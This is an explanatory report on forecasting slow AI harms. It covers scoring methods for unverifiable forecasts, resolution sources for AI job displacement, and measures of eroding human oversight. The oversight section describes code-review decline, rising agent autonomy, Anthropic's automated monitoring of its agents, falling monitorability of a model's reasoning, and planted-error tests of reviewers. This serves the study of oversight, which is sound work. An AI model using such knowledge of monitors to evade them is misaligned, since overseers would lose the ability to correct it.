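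Some of that gap may come from the measure. It sums the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so it favors narrow ranges, even when a wide range would be more honest. The typical range in the ordinary scoring group was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

A bigger reservation is that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the instructions described as exceptionally accurate, rather than those of another team like their own. Lehmann thinks this gave participants a stronger reason to be truthful. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so those outcomes still influenced participants' scores indirectly. Scores on a question about 2050 would have no such link to the outcome.

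The second study, in the summer of 2020, did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. Each team had about a dozen proven forecasters, who spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 hypothetical policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Their pooled forecasts favored a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with an estimated saving of over 40,000 lives that year.

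Nobody can check those estimates directly, but Karger and colleagues compared them with later research. That research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but it found weaker evidence that stay-at-home orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average. One reason, given by seven forecasters, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

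### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the second team with later forecasters. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and post their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast stands in for the outcome. Each earlier forecaster earns:

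Payoff = r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before hers, q is her own and r is the last one. Suppose she moves the market from 30% to 50% and it closes at 60%. She scores 0.6 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) = 0.17. If it closes at 20%, she scores −0.17. Repeating the previous forecast always scores zero, so forecasters who all copy one number score nothing.

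Forecasters could still raise their scores by misleading the next person. Suppose the market stands at 50% and one forecaster's evidence brings her to 49%, but everyone knows that different evidence could have brought her to 99%. If the next person knows almost nothing else and the market then closes, she can post 99% and he will believe her. On the logarithmic score, where higher is better, she gets −0.06 by lying and −0.69 by telling the truth.

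Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last few forecasters a flat fee. Everyone else is followed by several forecasters whose evidence would dilute a lie. An organizer who wants about 100 scored forecasts and 20 flat-fee ones would set the chance of closing after each forecast at 1 in 120.

Their proof that honesty is a stable strategy assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. They call empirical tests the most important next step. Lehmann reviews two earlier experiments on simpler markets that paid out at their own closing price. In one, these markets were as accurate as ordinary markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have known which kind of market they were in. In the other, with 78 participants, these markets did slightly worse than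 an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes/no questions.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they can still reach an official who can overturn a decision. Thirty say no, but everyone predicted that 20 would. Answering "no" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, while answering "yes" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

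Answering honestly is the best strategy because people's own experience is evidence about everyone else's. Someone who couldn't reach an official will expect more "no" answers than someone who could. She should therefore think others underestimate how common her answer is, which makes it her best choice.

The Bayesian truth serum suits surveys of experience better than forecasts. It needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and its formula ignores the order of the answers. In a study of long-term energy prices that Lehmann describes, experts scored well for forecasting that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, but badly for choosing the range in between.

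Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum have told participants that honest answers earn more, without explaining the scoring. This often made answers more truthful, which shows that participants believed the claim but doesn't show that the formula works.

### Evidence from newer tests

Lehmann's review, revised in May 2025, covers more than 25 methods and several recent experiments. In a 2025 study of unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that, compared with no reward, scoring people against the pooled forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

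In one experiment, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked participants which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen. Participants could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the chosen box, and more work led to more accurate answers. Those paid for being right did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on other participants' answers, then those paid a flat fee. However, a similar betting method had no effect on truthfulness in a separate 2025 study.

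Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to justify recommending these methods for science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, because a reward cannot motivate people who don't understand how to earn it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods reward agreement in some form, so a shared error can score as well as a shared insight. Suppose two teams rely on statistics that leave out freelancers, and both put the chance of severe job displacement at 10%. Only one forecaster, who has studied freelancers, notices the omission, and she believes the chance is 40%. Reciprocal scoring would penalize her for reporting 40%, because her squared error against the other team's median would be 0.09, compared with zero if she reported 10%.

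The COVID-19 study shows how large a shared error can be. The forecasters' pooled median for US deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The country had recorded nearly 317,000 by September 29. If the other team's median was near 110,000, a forecaster who predicted 317,000 would have been among the worst paid. Scoring against actual deaths would have rewarded her and shown the organizers which forecasters to trust.

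Teams forecasting gradual harms are especially likely to share blind spots. Few statistics track these harms, so both teams would probably consult the same ones. Like the judges on a panel, people on both teams may also have grown used to the change. Two teams of AI forecasters running on the same model could agree almost perfectly even if the model was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes a similar point about the COVID-19 estimates. Even if the forecasters had matched the best scientific paper on the subject, they might have found that paper and copied its results.

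Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. A forecaster who expects the other team to be biased has a reason to copy that bias, but Karger and colleagues reply that she has no reason to expect bias from people with strong track records. Those records come mostly from questions that resolved fairly soon, however, so they may be weak evidence of skill at judging slow social change.

To handle evidence that only one person has found, they recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if all 50 search the same places, they find it together or not at all, and the chance of missing it stays at 90%. Each team would therefore benefit from a mix of members with different sources, such as labor economists and union organizers.

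Their responses to concerns about laziness and cheating are more practical. Organizers can require visible contributions to team discussions, keep team membership anonymous and use more than two teams.

Two of the researchers were more cautious in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which advises treating agreement-based scores "warily, as imperfect proxies" until they prove useful, for example by predicting objective indicators. It also suggests asking forecasters for their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's median. In the freelancer example, the expert could then answer 40% and 10%, and the organizers would see the disagreement. She would get no immediate reward for the 40%, though, so this relies on her wanting to be right.

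### When to use a short-term question instead

A short-term question with a clear link to the harm is usually better than scoring forecasts against each other. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs, whatever others report. The outcome can also expose a shared mistake. If two teams both give a 10% chance that labor's share of income will fall by a percentage point by 2029, and it does, that is evidence against their shared view that comparing their forecasts could not have provided. The best short-term questions are those whose answers would most change forecasters' views of the long-term harm.

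Reciprocal scoring is more useful when people disagree about causes. A fall in labor's share of income by 2029 would not settle how much of the fall was due to AI, but two teams could forecast each other's estimates of AI's contribution.

Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, pairs a long-term question with a short-term one that will resolve. Each person picks an answer to the long-term question, such as whether labor's share will be below 50% in 2050, and forecasts the short-term one. She earns money for her own accuracy on the short-term question and for the accuracy of others who chose the same long-term answer. If she thinks people who share her view of 2050 will also make the best short-term forecasts, she has a reason to state that view honestly.

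This fails if people disagree about how the questions are related. A study in Warsaw paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people who gave more to one would give more to the other, and 25% thought they would give less.

Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of shorter questions for outcomes decades away. Forecasters in 2026 would predict what the forecast for 2100 will be in 2031, those in 2031 would predict the 2036 forecast, and so on until the last group predicts the outcome itself. Each group would be scored within five years by people with more evidence, so forecasters would lose money on a blind spot if new evidence exposed it in that time. If nobody can ever verify a harm, the chain has no final outcome, and a mistake that every group shared would still go unpenalized.

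## Resolving questions about job displacement

Governments and private firms publish so much data about jobs that a question about displacement can usually be resolved. Choosing which measure to use is harder, because one can improve while another worsens. In early December 2026, Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reported that Americans had filed 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in a week, the fewest since 1969. Yet employers' announced job cuts had risen 71% in a month.

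A question writer can rely on the reasons employers give for cutting jobs, the legal notices they file before mass layoffs, or employment statistics and economists' studies of them.

### The reasons employers give

No US agency counts the jobs lost to AI, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). Journalists usually quote a figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by stated reason. AI has been one of the reasons since 2023. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, which was 21% of the total and 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

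That eleven-month total is smaller than the number of new unemployment claims in a single week of a very low year, and it accumulated in bursts.

| Month | Job cuts that employers blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

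These figures come from IndustryWeek's *Challenger Report* (2025), International Business Times, and three of the firm's reports: the *2025 Year-End Challenger Report*, the *Challenger Report* for May 2026, and the *Challenger Report July 2026*. The November figure is the eleven-month total minus the 121,401 cuts through October.

A few large announcements probably explain most of the 17-fold jump in job cuts attributed to AI between October and November, since AI systems did not become that much better at replacing people in a month. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

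The firm classifies a cut by the employer's wording. In July 2026, Visa announced a 7% workforce reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and the firm counted it under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. The firm entered the jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", its category for cuts where an employer gives new technology as the main reason but only alludes to AI.

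The hedged category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 and only 12 in the first seven months of 2026, so employers who used to hint at AI may now be naming it. The explicit AI count more than doubled, from 54,836 in all of 2025 to 112,713 in January to July 2026. With the hedged category added to both periods, the total rose only about 50%, from 75,055 to 112,725.

Challenger thinks publicity drives how companies word their layoff announcements. Naming AI can please investors but put off current and future employees, and he has seen companies swing from hedging to citing it aggressively. In an extreme example of investor enthusiasm, CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares of the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a shift toward AI. In CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*, Ben May of the advisory firm Oxford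 Economics suspects that some companies blame technology to avoid admitting they hired too many people. *AI-Washing* (aicentral, 2026) recounts the research firm Forrester's finding that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI system ready to take over the work.

An employer can also truthfully cite AI as a reason for job cuts when no AI system has taken over anyone's tasks. Some technology companies, for example, cut staff to pay for AI investment. In Challenger's view, the money for those roles is going to AI even where AI is not doing the work. Whether such cuts count as displacement by AI depends on the question writer's definition, but the firm's figures don't separate them from cuts where AI took over the work.

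The dates are also imprecise, because Challenger records the full announced figure at once even when an employer spreads the cuts over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Challenger told Marketplace that the company had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" the cuts to AI, which seems close to the definition of "possibly AI". Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, so how one large employer is classified could change the AI total by thousands.

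Other trackers use different units. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events by July 1, 2026, and that AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 23% of the jobs cut in the first half of 2026 to AI. Both figures could be accurate, because SkillSyncer's percentage is a share of events, not jobs, and includes automation other than AI.

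Even a question that names the Challenger series needs an exact source and date. CBS News gave the total for April 2026 as 88,387, while the firm's own reports give 83,387. In July, AI was the top reason cited so far that year, with 112,713 cuts against 90,075 for market and economic conditions. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026), so whether AI led the list for 2026 depended on the month in which a forecaster checked.

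Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) rightly describes the Challenger series as a record of stated reasons, not an independent measure of causes. The series suits questions about the reasons employers give, but it is a poor source for whether AI caused the cuts. Challenger expects it to become less reliable for that purpose, because companies will choose their words more carefully as regulations take shape.

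### The notices employers must file

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger US employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. In 2025, New York's labor department began requiring businesses to disclose in these notices whether AI was behind the layoffs. Giella reported in December 2026 that no employer had cited AI in a notice in the year since the change.

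During roughly the same period, employers nationwide publicly attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI. Either AI was not causing large layoffs in New York or employers were not reporting them. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether disclosure is mandatory.

A forecasting question about these notices would be easy to resolve, since anyone can read the forms. But a "no" would be weak evidence that AI had not displaced workers in New York, because employers gain nothing by mentioning AI to a state agency, even if mentioning it on an earnings call impresses investors.

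California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, asks for more detail. It applies when AI or another automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part". According to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), the employer's notice must then include:

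- the number of layoffs that AI or automation largely caused, with the occupations and work locations
- the job functions that the employer will automate
- the type of technology
- a statement at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement

California's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter. Since employers have to name the type of technology, a resolver could separate AI from other technology, such as conveyor belts.

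Reports disagree on when the filing requirement starts. National Law Review gives January 1, 2027, and Giella gives July 2027. Both could be right if employers' duties begin some months after the law takes effect. A question covering the first half of 2027 could resolve no because nobody had to file yet, so its writer should take the date from the statute, not the coverage. The first year is also a bad baseline, because a rise in the second year could just mean that employers had learned to use the form.

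The new duty covers only layoffs that already required a notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. A mass layoff is one that affects 50 or more employees at a site that has had at least 75 people in the past year. A layoff of twelve nurses in California would fall well short of that threshold. The employer also first judges whether AI was a "substantial" cause, and anyone who disagreed would need to know a lot about the company's plans.

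Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect in October 2026 and, Giella reports, requires employers to address in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. Question writers can compare Connecticut with the other two states, but adding up the three states' figures would be a mistake because each state uses different wording and a different standard for what counts as a sufficient cause. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which could eventually provide a national figure.

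### Estimating employment without AI

Economists who want to measure AI's effect need an estimate of what would have happened without it. They usually get one by comparing occupations.

1. They score each occupation for exposure, meaning how much of its work AI can do or already does. Some scores compare typical tasks with what AI systems are good at. Anthropic's score uses records of what people ask Claude to do.
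2. They sort workers into groups by exposure, often within age bands.
3. They measure how employment in each group has changed since a date before generative AI spread.
4. They take the change in the less exposed group as the change the more exposed group would have had without AI. The difference is their estimate of AI's effect.

The best-known example is *Canaries in the coal mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of Americans. By November 2025 they had found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed jobs, according to aicentral. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

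A gap of 19% can arise even if fewer than 19% of these jobs disappeared, because the comparison counts people who move from exposed to less exposed occupations twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Suppose each group of occupations employed 100 young people in 2022, and AI leads ten of them to become electricians instead of programmers. The counts change to 90 and 110, so employment in exposed occupations is now 18% lower than in the comparison group, although only 10% of exposed jobs disappeared and nobody is out of work.

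The method also assumes that the two groups would have moved together without AI. There are reasons to doubt this, most clearly in software. International Business Times reports that Indeed's index of US job postings for software developers fell from 233.8 at its 2022 peak to 61.1 in May 2025, then rose to 78.1 in October 2026. The hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so a comparison that starts at the peak may count the end of the boom as an effect of AI. The Stanford team compares workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit a whole company but would not remove a slump in demand for one kind of worker across many companies.

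Remote work could produce the same gap. Jobs done at a computer are exposed to AI and are also easy to do from home. If managers avoid hiring beginners into remote teams because they are hard to train at a distance, young people in exposed occupations would fall behind even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) reported that the pattern held when they left out occupations suited to remote work. This is some evidence against the remote work explanation, but leaving out those occupations also removes many of the most exposed ones, so the remaining comparison is less informative about AI.

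Across the whole economy, the Budget Lab at Yale found no widespread displacement, according to aicentral, and the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor saw few signs that AI was causing mass job losses, according to International Business Times. These results are consistent with the Stanford estimate. If young workers in the most exposed jobs were 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 0.4% of all jobs, and national figures move by more than that for other reasons. Indeed and Glassdoor also found that postings for senior roles had risen 19% since January 2022, while entry-level postings had fallen about 4%.

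The question "Has AI reduced employment?" could resolve yes based on the Stanford study and no based on the Yale one. The criteria have to name the group of workers, the comparison group, the baseline month and the exposure scores. The choice of scores matters because different sets of scores can differ for whole professions, and their makers can revise them as AI improves.

California has also announced an AI-Unemployment Tracker that draws on unemployment insurance claims, as Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) reports. Claims have an advantage over the Challenger count because they record people who lost work rather than what employers chose to say about it. Using them still requires a way to decide which claims to connect with AI, and they miss new graduates, who generally can't claim because they have no earnings record.

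### Jobs that vanish without a layoff

An employer can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service workers, 15% of them leave each year, and it stops replacing them because a chatbot handles the extra calls. After three years it has 614. The company has made no announcement and filed no notice, and workers who quit usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so none of the 386 lost jobs appears in the layoff data.

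Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labor data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that she thinks AI is affecting hiring more than layoffs. If she is right, a question that resolves based on layoffs will tend to resolve no even as the harm grows, and most of the people it leaves out will be looking for a first job.

Headcounts do include these losses. Oracle's annual filing for fiscal 2026 showed that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000, a net change that includes everyone who left or joined, but it gives no cause. Payroll and household surveys also count these losses without giving a cause, and the unemployment rate has the further problem of leaving out people who have stopped looking for work. A question writer who wants to include hiring that never happened should use employment as a share of an age group.

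New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it as of July 22. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many workers AI had displaced and how many vacant positions they had chosen not to refill because of AI. The act could supply the only official count of these unfilled positions, but the count would consist of companies' own guesses.

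### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus (2026) launched a tournament of 93 questions on how AI might change American work and planned to open a public results page on April 20, 2026. The questions cover employment in particular occupations, such as software development and registered nursing, as well as unemployment among new graduates, daily use of AI at work and labor's share of national income. Most of the $35,000 in prizes is for forecasts, with $10,000 to be paid in 2031 and $20,000 in 2036.

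Almost all questions about job displacement can be resolved without deciding what AI caused. For example, a question about how much employment in an occupation will change from its 2025 level can be resolved with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose yearly survey covers 830 occupations. The BLS advises caution when using that survey to measure trends. One problem is that the occupational classification could change, so Metaculus has promised to convert any new classification back to the 2025 one for its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Questions that relied on the Census Bureau's survey would have needed the same kind of precaution when the bureau changed the survey's wording.

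Occupation names can still mislead. The BLS projects that employment of computer programmers will fall 7% between 2025 and 2035, while employment of software developers, a broader group who also design systems, will grow. A company could move people from the shrinking category to the growing one by changing their job titles. The question "Will there be fewer coding jobs?" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which occupations it counts.

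Metaculus reports that when its hub launched, forecasters expected total US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035. A later edition forecast changes of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. The BLS projects growth of about 3% over the decade. Metaculus acknowledges that its forecasts "cannot be claimed to be solely driven by AI", but it treats the BLS projection as a rough baseline for a world with little or no AI. Compared with that baseline, the −4% forecast would put AI's effect at around seven percentage points.

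The BLS baseline may already include some effect of AI, because the BLS cites automation, including AI, as one reason for the decline it expects in programmer employment. If so, the gap between the baseline and the forecasts understates the effect forecasters expect from AI. The gap could also overstate that effect, since forecasters and the BLS may disagree about recessions or immigration.

Metaculus' other evidence is the reasoning of its professional forecasters, most of whom attribute their forecasts mainly to AI. One forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, counting people who give up looking for work. Another doubts that AI caused most of the layoffs companies have blamed on it.

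The hub also asks for employment forecasts that assume GDP keeps growing, and for others that assume AI benchmarks stagnate. Metaculus plans to publish the comparison later. The difference between the stagnation forecast and the ordinary one may not equal the effect of AI progress, because AI might stagnate after investors lose faith and stop building data centers, and that crash would cost jobs too. If the stagnation forecast were 1% growth and the ordinary one a 4% fall, the five-point difference would then understate AI's effect on employment. Requiring GDP growth has the opposite problem. If AI both destroys jobs and raises output, looking only at worlds with growing GDP does not isolate AI's effect.

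One of the hub's charts compares the most and least vulnerable occupations. Metaculus forms these groups by choosing the three categories with the worst forecasts for 2035 and the three with the best, so the selection itself produces a gap between the lines. At launch, the groups stood at −17.2% and +4.6%. This gap shows how far forecasts for individual occupations differ, but it does not test whether exposure scores predict job losses.

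### Three questions about the same harm

Suppose the harm is that AI leaves Americans with fewer jobs than they would otherwise have had. Here is one question for each type of source, all covering 2028.

**Stated reasons**

> Will Challenger, Gray & Christmas list "Artificial Intelligence" as the reason for more than 200,000 US job cuts in 2028? Administrators use the firm's year-end report and ignore later revisions. Cuts in the "possibly AI" category do not count. If the firm ends or redefines the AI category, administrators annul the question.

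**Legal notices**

> Will California's technology displacement notices for 2028 cover at least 10,000 workers whose employers name AI as the technology? Administrators use the state's published summaries as of July 1, 2029, and consult the notices if the summaries don't separate AI from other automation. If neither is available, they annul the question.

**Exposure comparison**

In December 2028, will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations be at least 25% below that of their peers? Administrators resolve this question using the groups, exposure scores and baseline from the Stanford team's August 2026 update. If the team hasn't published this figure by the end of 2029, an economist the administrators named in advance repeats the calculation on the same payroll data. If that is impossible, the administrators annul the question.

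Suppose that in 2028 AI leads US employers to eliminate 100,000 jobs through layoffs and leave another 400,000 unfilled, most of which would have gone to beginners.

Companies announce 220,000 cuts and blame AI for all of them, although 130,000 are due to weak sales or won't happen until 2030. In California, AI causes 12,000 layoffs. Half are in groups too small to require a notice, and the employers responsible for another 4,000 decide that AI was not a substantial cause. The hiring freeze widens the gap for young workers from 19% to 28%.

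| Question | Threshold | Figure for 2028 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | More than 200,000 cuts | 220,000 | Yes |
| Legal notices | At least 10,000 workers | 2,000 | No |
| Exposure comparison | At least 25% below peers | 28% | Yes |

All three resolutions follow the rules, and none of the figures is close to 500,000. The stated-reasons question resolves yes largely because of cuts that AI didn't cause or that haven't happened. If companies became embarrassed to blame AI and cited it for only 60,000 cuts, the question would resolve no, though just as many jobs would be lost. The notice question would resolve no even if every employer filed honestly, because only 6,000 of the layoffs in California are large enough to report. The exposure question would resolve yes even if remote work had caused the 28% gap.

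Lowering the notice threshold to 2,000 would make all three questions agree here, but nobody could know to do that in 2026. It is better to interpret the disagreement. If the exposure question resolves yes and the notice question resolves no, that suggests employers are hiring fewer people but not dismissing many. If only stated reasons rise, that suggests a change in what companies want to say. An organizer who can ask only one question should ask about the employment rate of 22- to 27-year-olds, which reflects jobs that employers never filled, and use a panel or reciprocal scoring to estimate the share due to AI.

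## Measuring the loss of human oversight

A loss of human oversight may not appear in any record, because an approval looks the same in a log whether the person spent an hour on the decision or two seconds. Job losses, by contrast, appear in payroll records even when nobody announces them.

The question "Is there a human in the loop?" resolves yes as long as a person has to approve what an AI system does, even if that person has lost the time, knowledge or authority to say no. Suppose a benefits office buys software that drafts decisions, and each official goes from 10 cases a day to 200. That leaves under two and a half minutes per case. A few years later, the newer officials have never decided a case without a draft, and managers question anyone who rejects many drafts. An official still signs every decision, so the question resolves yes throughout.

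Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, described a similar change in his own work, writing that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him as evidence that the volume of AI output can overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

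Software development is the best place to look for indicators, because programmers review one another's work on platforms that log who reviewed what, when, and with what comments.

### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague traditionally checks before they are added to the main codebase.

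| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Both before and after this growth, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, and all of those would count as having a human in the loop.

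The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell, but the number they reviewed rose. If the 89% applied when output was at its early 2025 level, then for every 100 pull requests in that period, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. By April 2026 there were 310, of which people reviewed 211 and skipped 99. The number reviewed more than doubled and the number skipped rose ninefold, so a question about "the amount of human review" would resolve differently from one about the share reviewed.

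He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also an unusually favorable setting for AI, with no spending limits on the tools, so its figures do not represent the industry average.

A broader dataset from Bodkin and colleagues, covering pull requests from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects, also suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. Comments could also have fallen because the code was cleaner or wordier.

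People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, and the typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally instead of pull requests. A forecasting question that sets a threshold on this data would have to specify the weighting as well as the source.

Time spent per review would be a more direct indicator, but neither study timed the reviewers. He and colleagues found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval and merging. This is elapsed time, and a change can wait for days but get only a minute of attention. Each reviewer handled twice as many changes, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. As a rough estimate, if reviewers' total hours stayed the same, each line got about 30% as much time as before.

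### Letting agents act without approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do exercise judgment when a request seems important enough.

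An earlier Anthropic study found that people grow more permissive with experience. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. That could reflect justified trust or growing carelessness. The Decoder reports from the same study that the 99.9th percentile for unattended stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so a question about the median would have resolved as "no change".

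The approval rate has since become a poor resolution source. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action, and the user sees an approval request only in some cases. Any approval rate published after that date mostly covers people who chose to keep the old prompts. It is therefore not comparable with earlier rates, the same problem that arose when the Census Bureau changed what its survey counted.

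### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also measures how much of its own research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any measured area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

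Anthropic's own models rated how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A modest rating error could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could easily move the figure across a 25% threshold.

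The index measures delegation, which can increase without oversight getting worse. Bodkin and colleagues point out that "leads" does not require the supervisor to understand the work. The line between AL4 and AL5 also depends on whether a person still approves the output, so a question about reaching AL5 would repeat the human-in-the-loop question.

Mint also gives figures on how Anthropic monitors its agents. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked over a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week went to human reviewers. If the number of cases sent to human reviewers rose to 500 a week, the agents might be behaving worse, or Anthropic might have hired more reviewers.

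Overseers also need to see what a system is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. Behavior can therefore improve while oversight gets harder, and an index that averaged the two might show no change.

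### Testing reviewers with planted errors

If reviewers at a government agency override 2% of 1,000 decisions made by an AI system, the system may have made about 20 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, or it may have made many more, most of which the reviewers approved with little scrutiny.

The agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by mixing in 50 decisions that it knows are wrong. If the reviewers catch only 10, their catch rate is 20%. Assuming they catch real errors at the same rate, the 20 overrides imply about 100 real errors, of which 80 got through. If they had caught 48 of the 50, the same 20 overrides would imply about 21 real errors, of which one got through.

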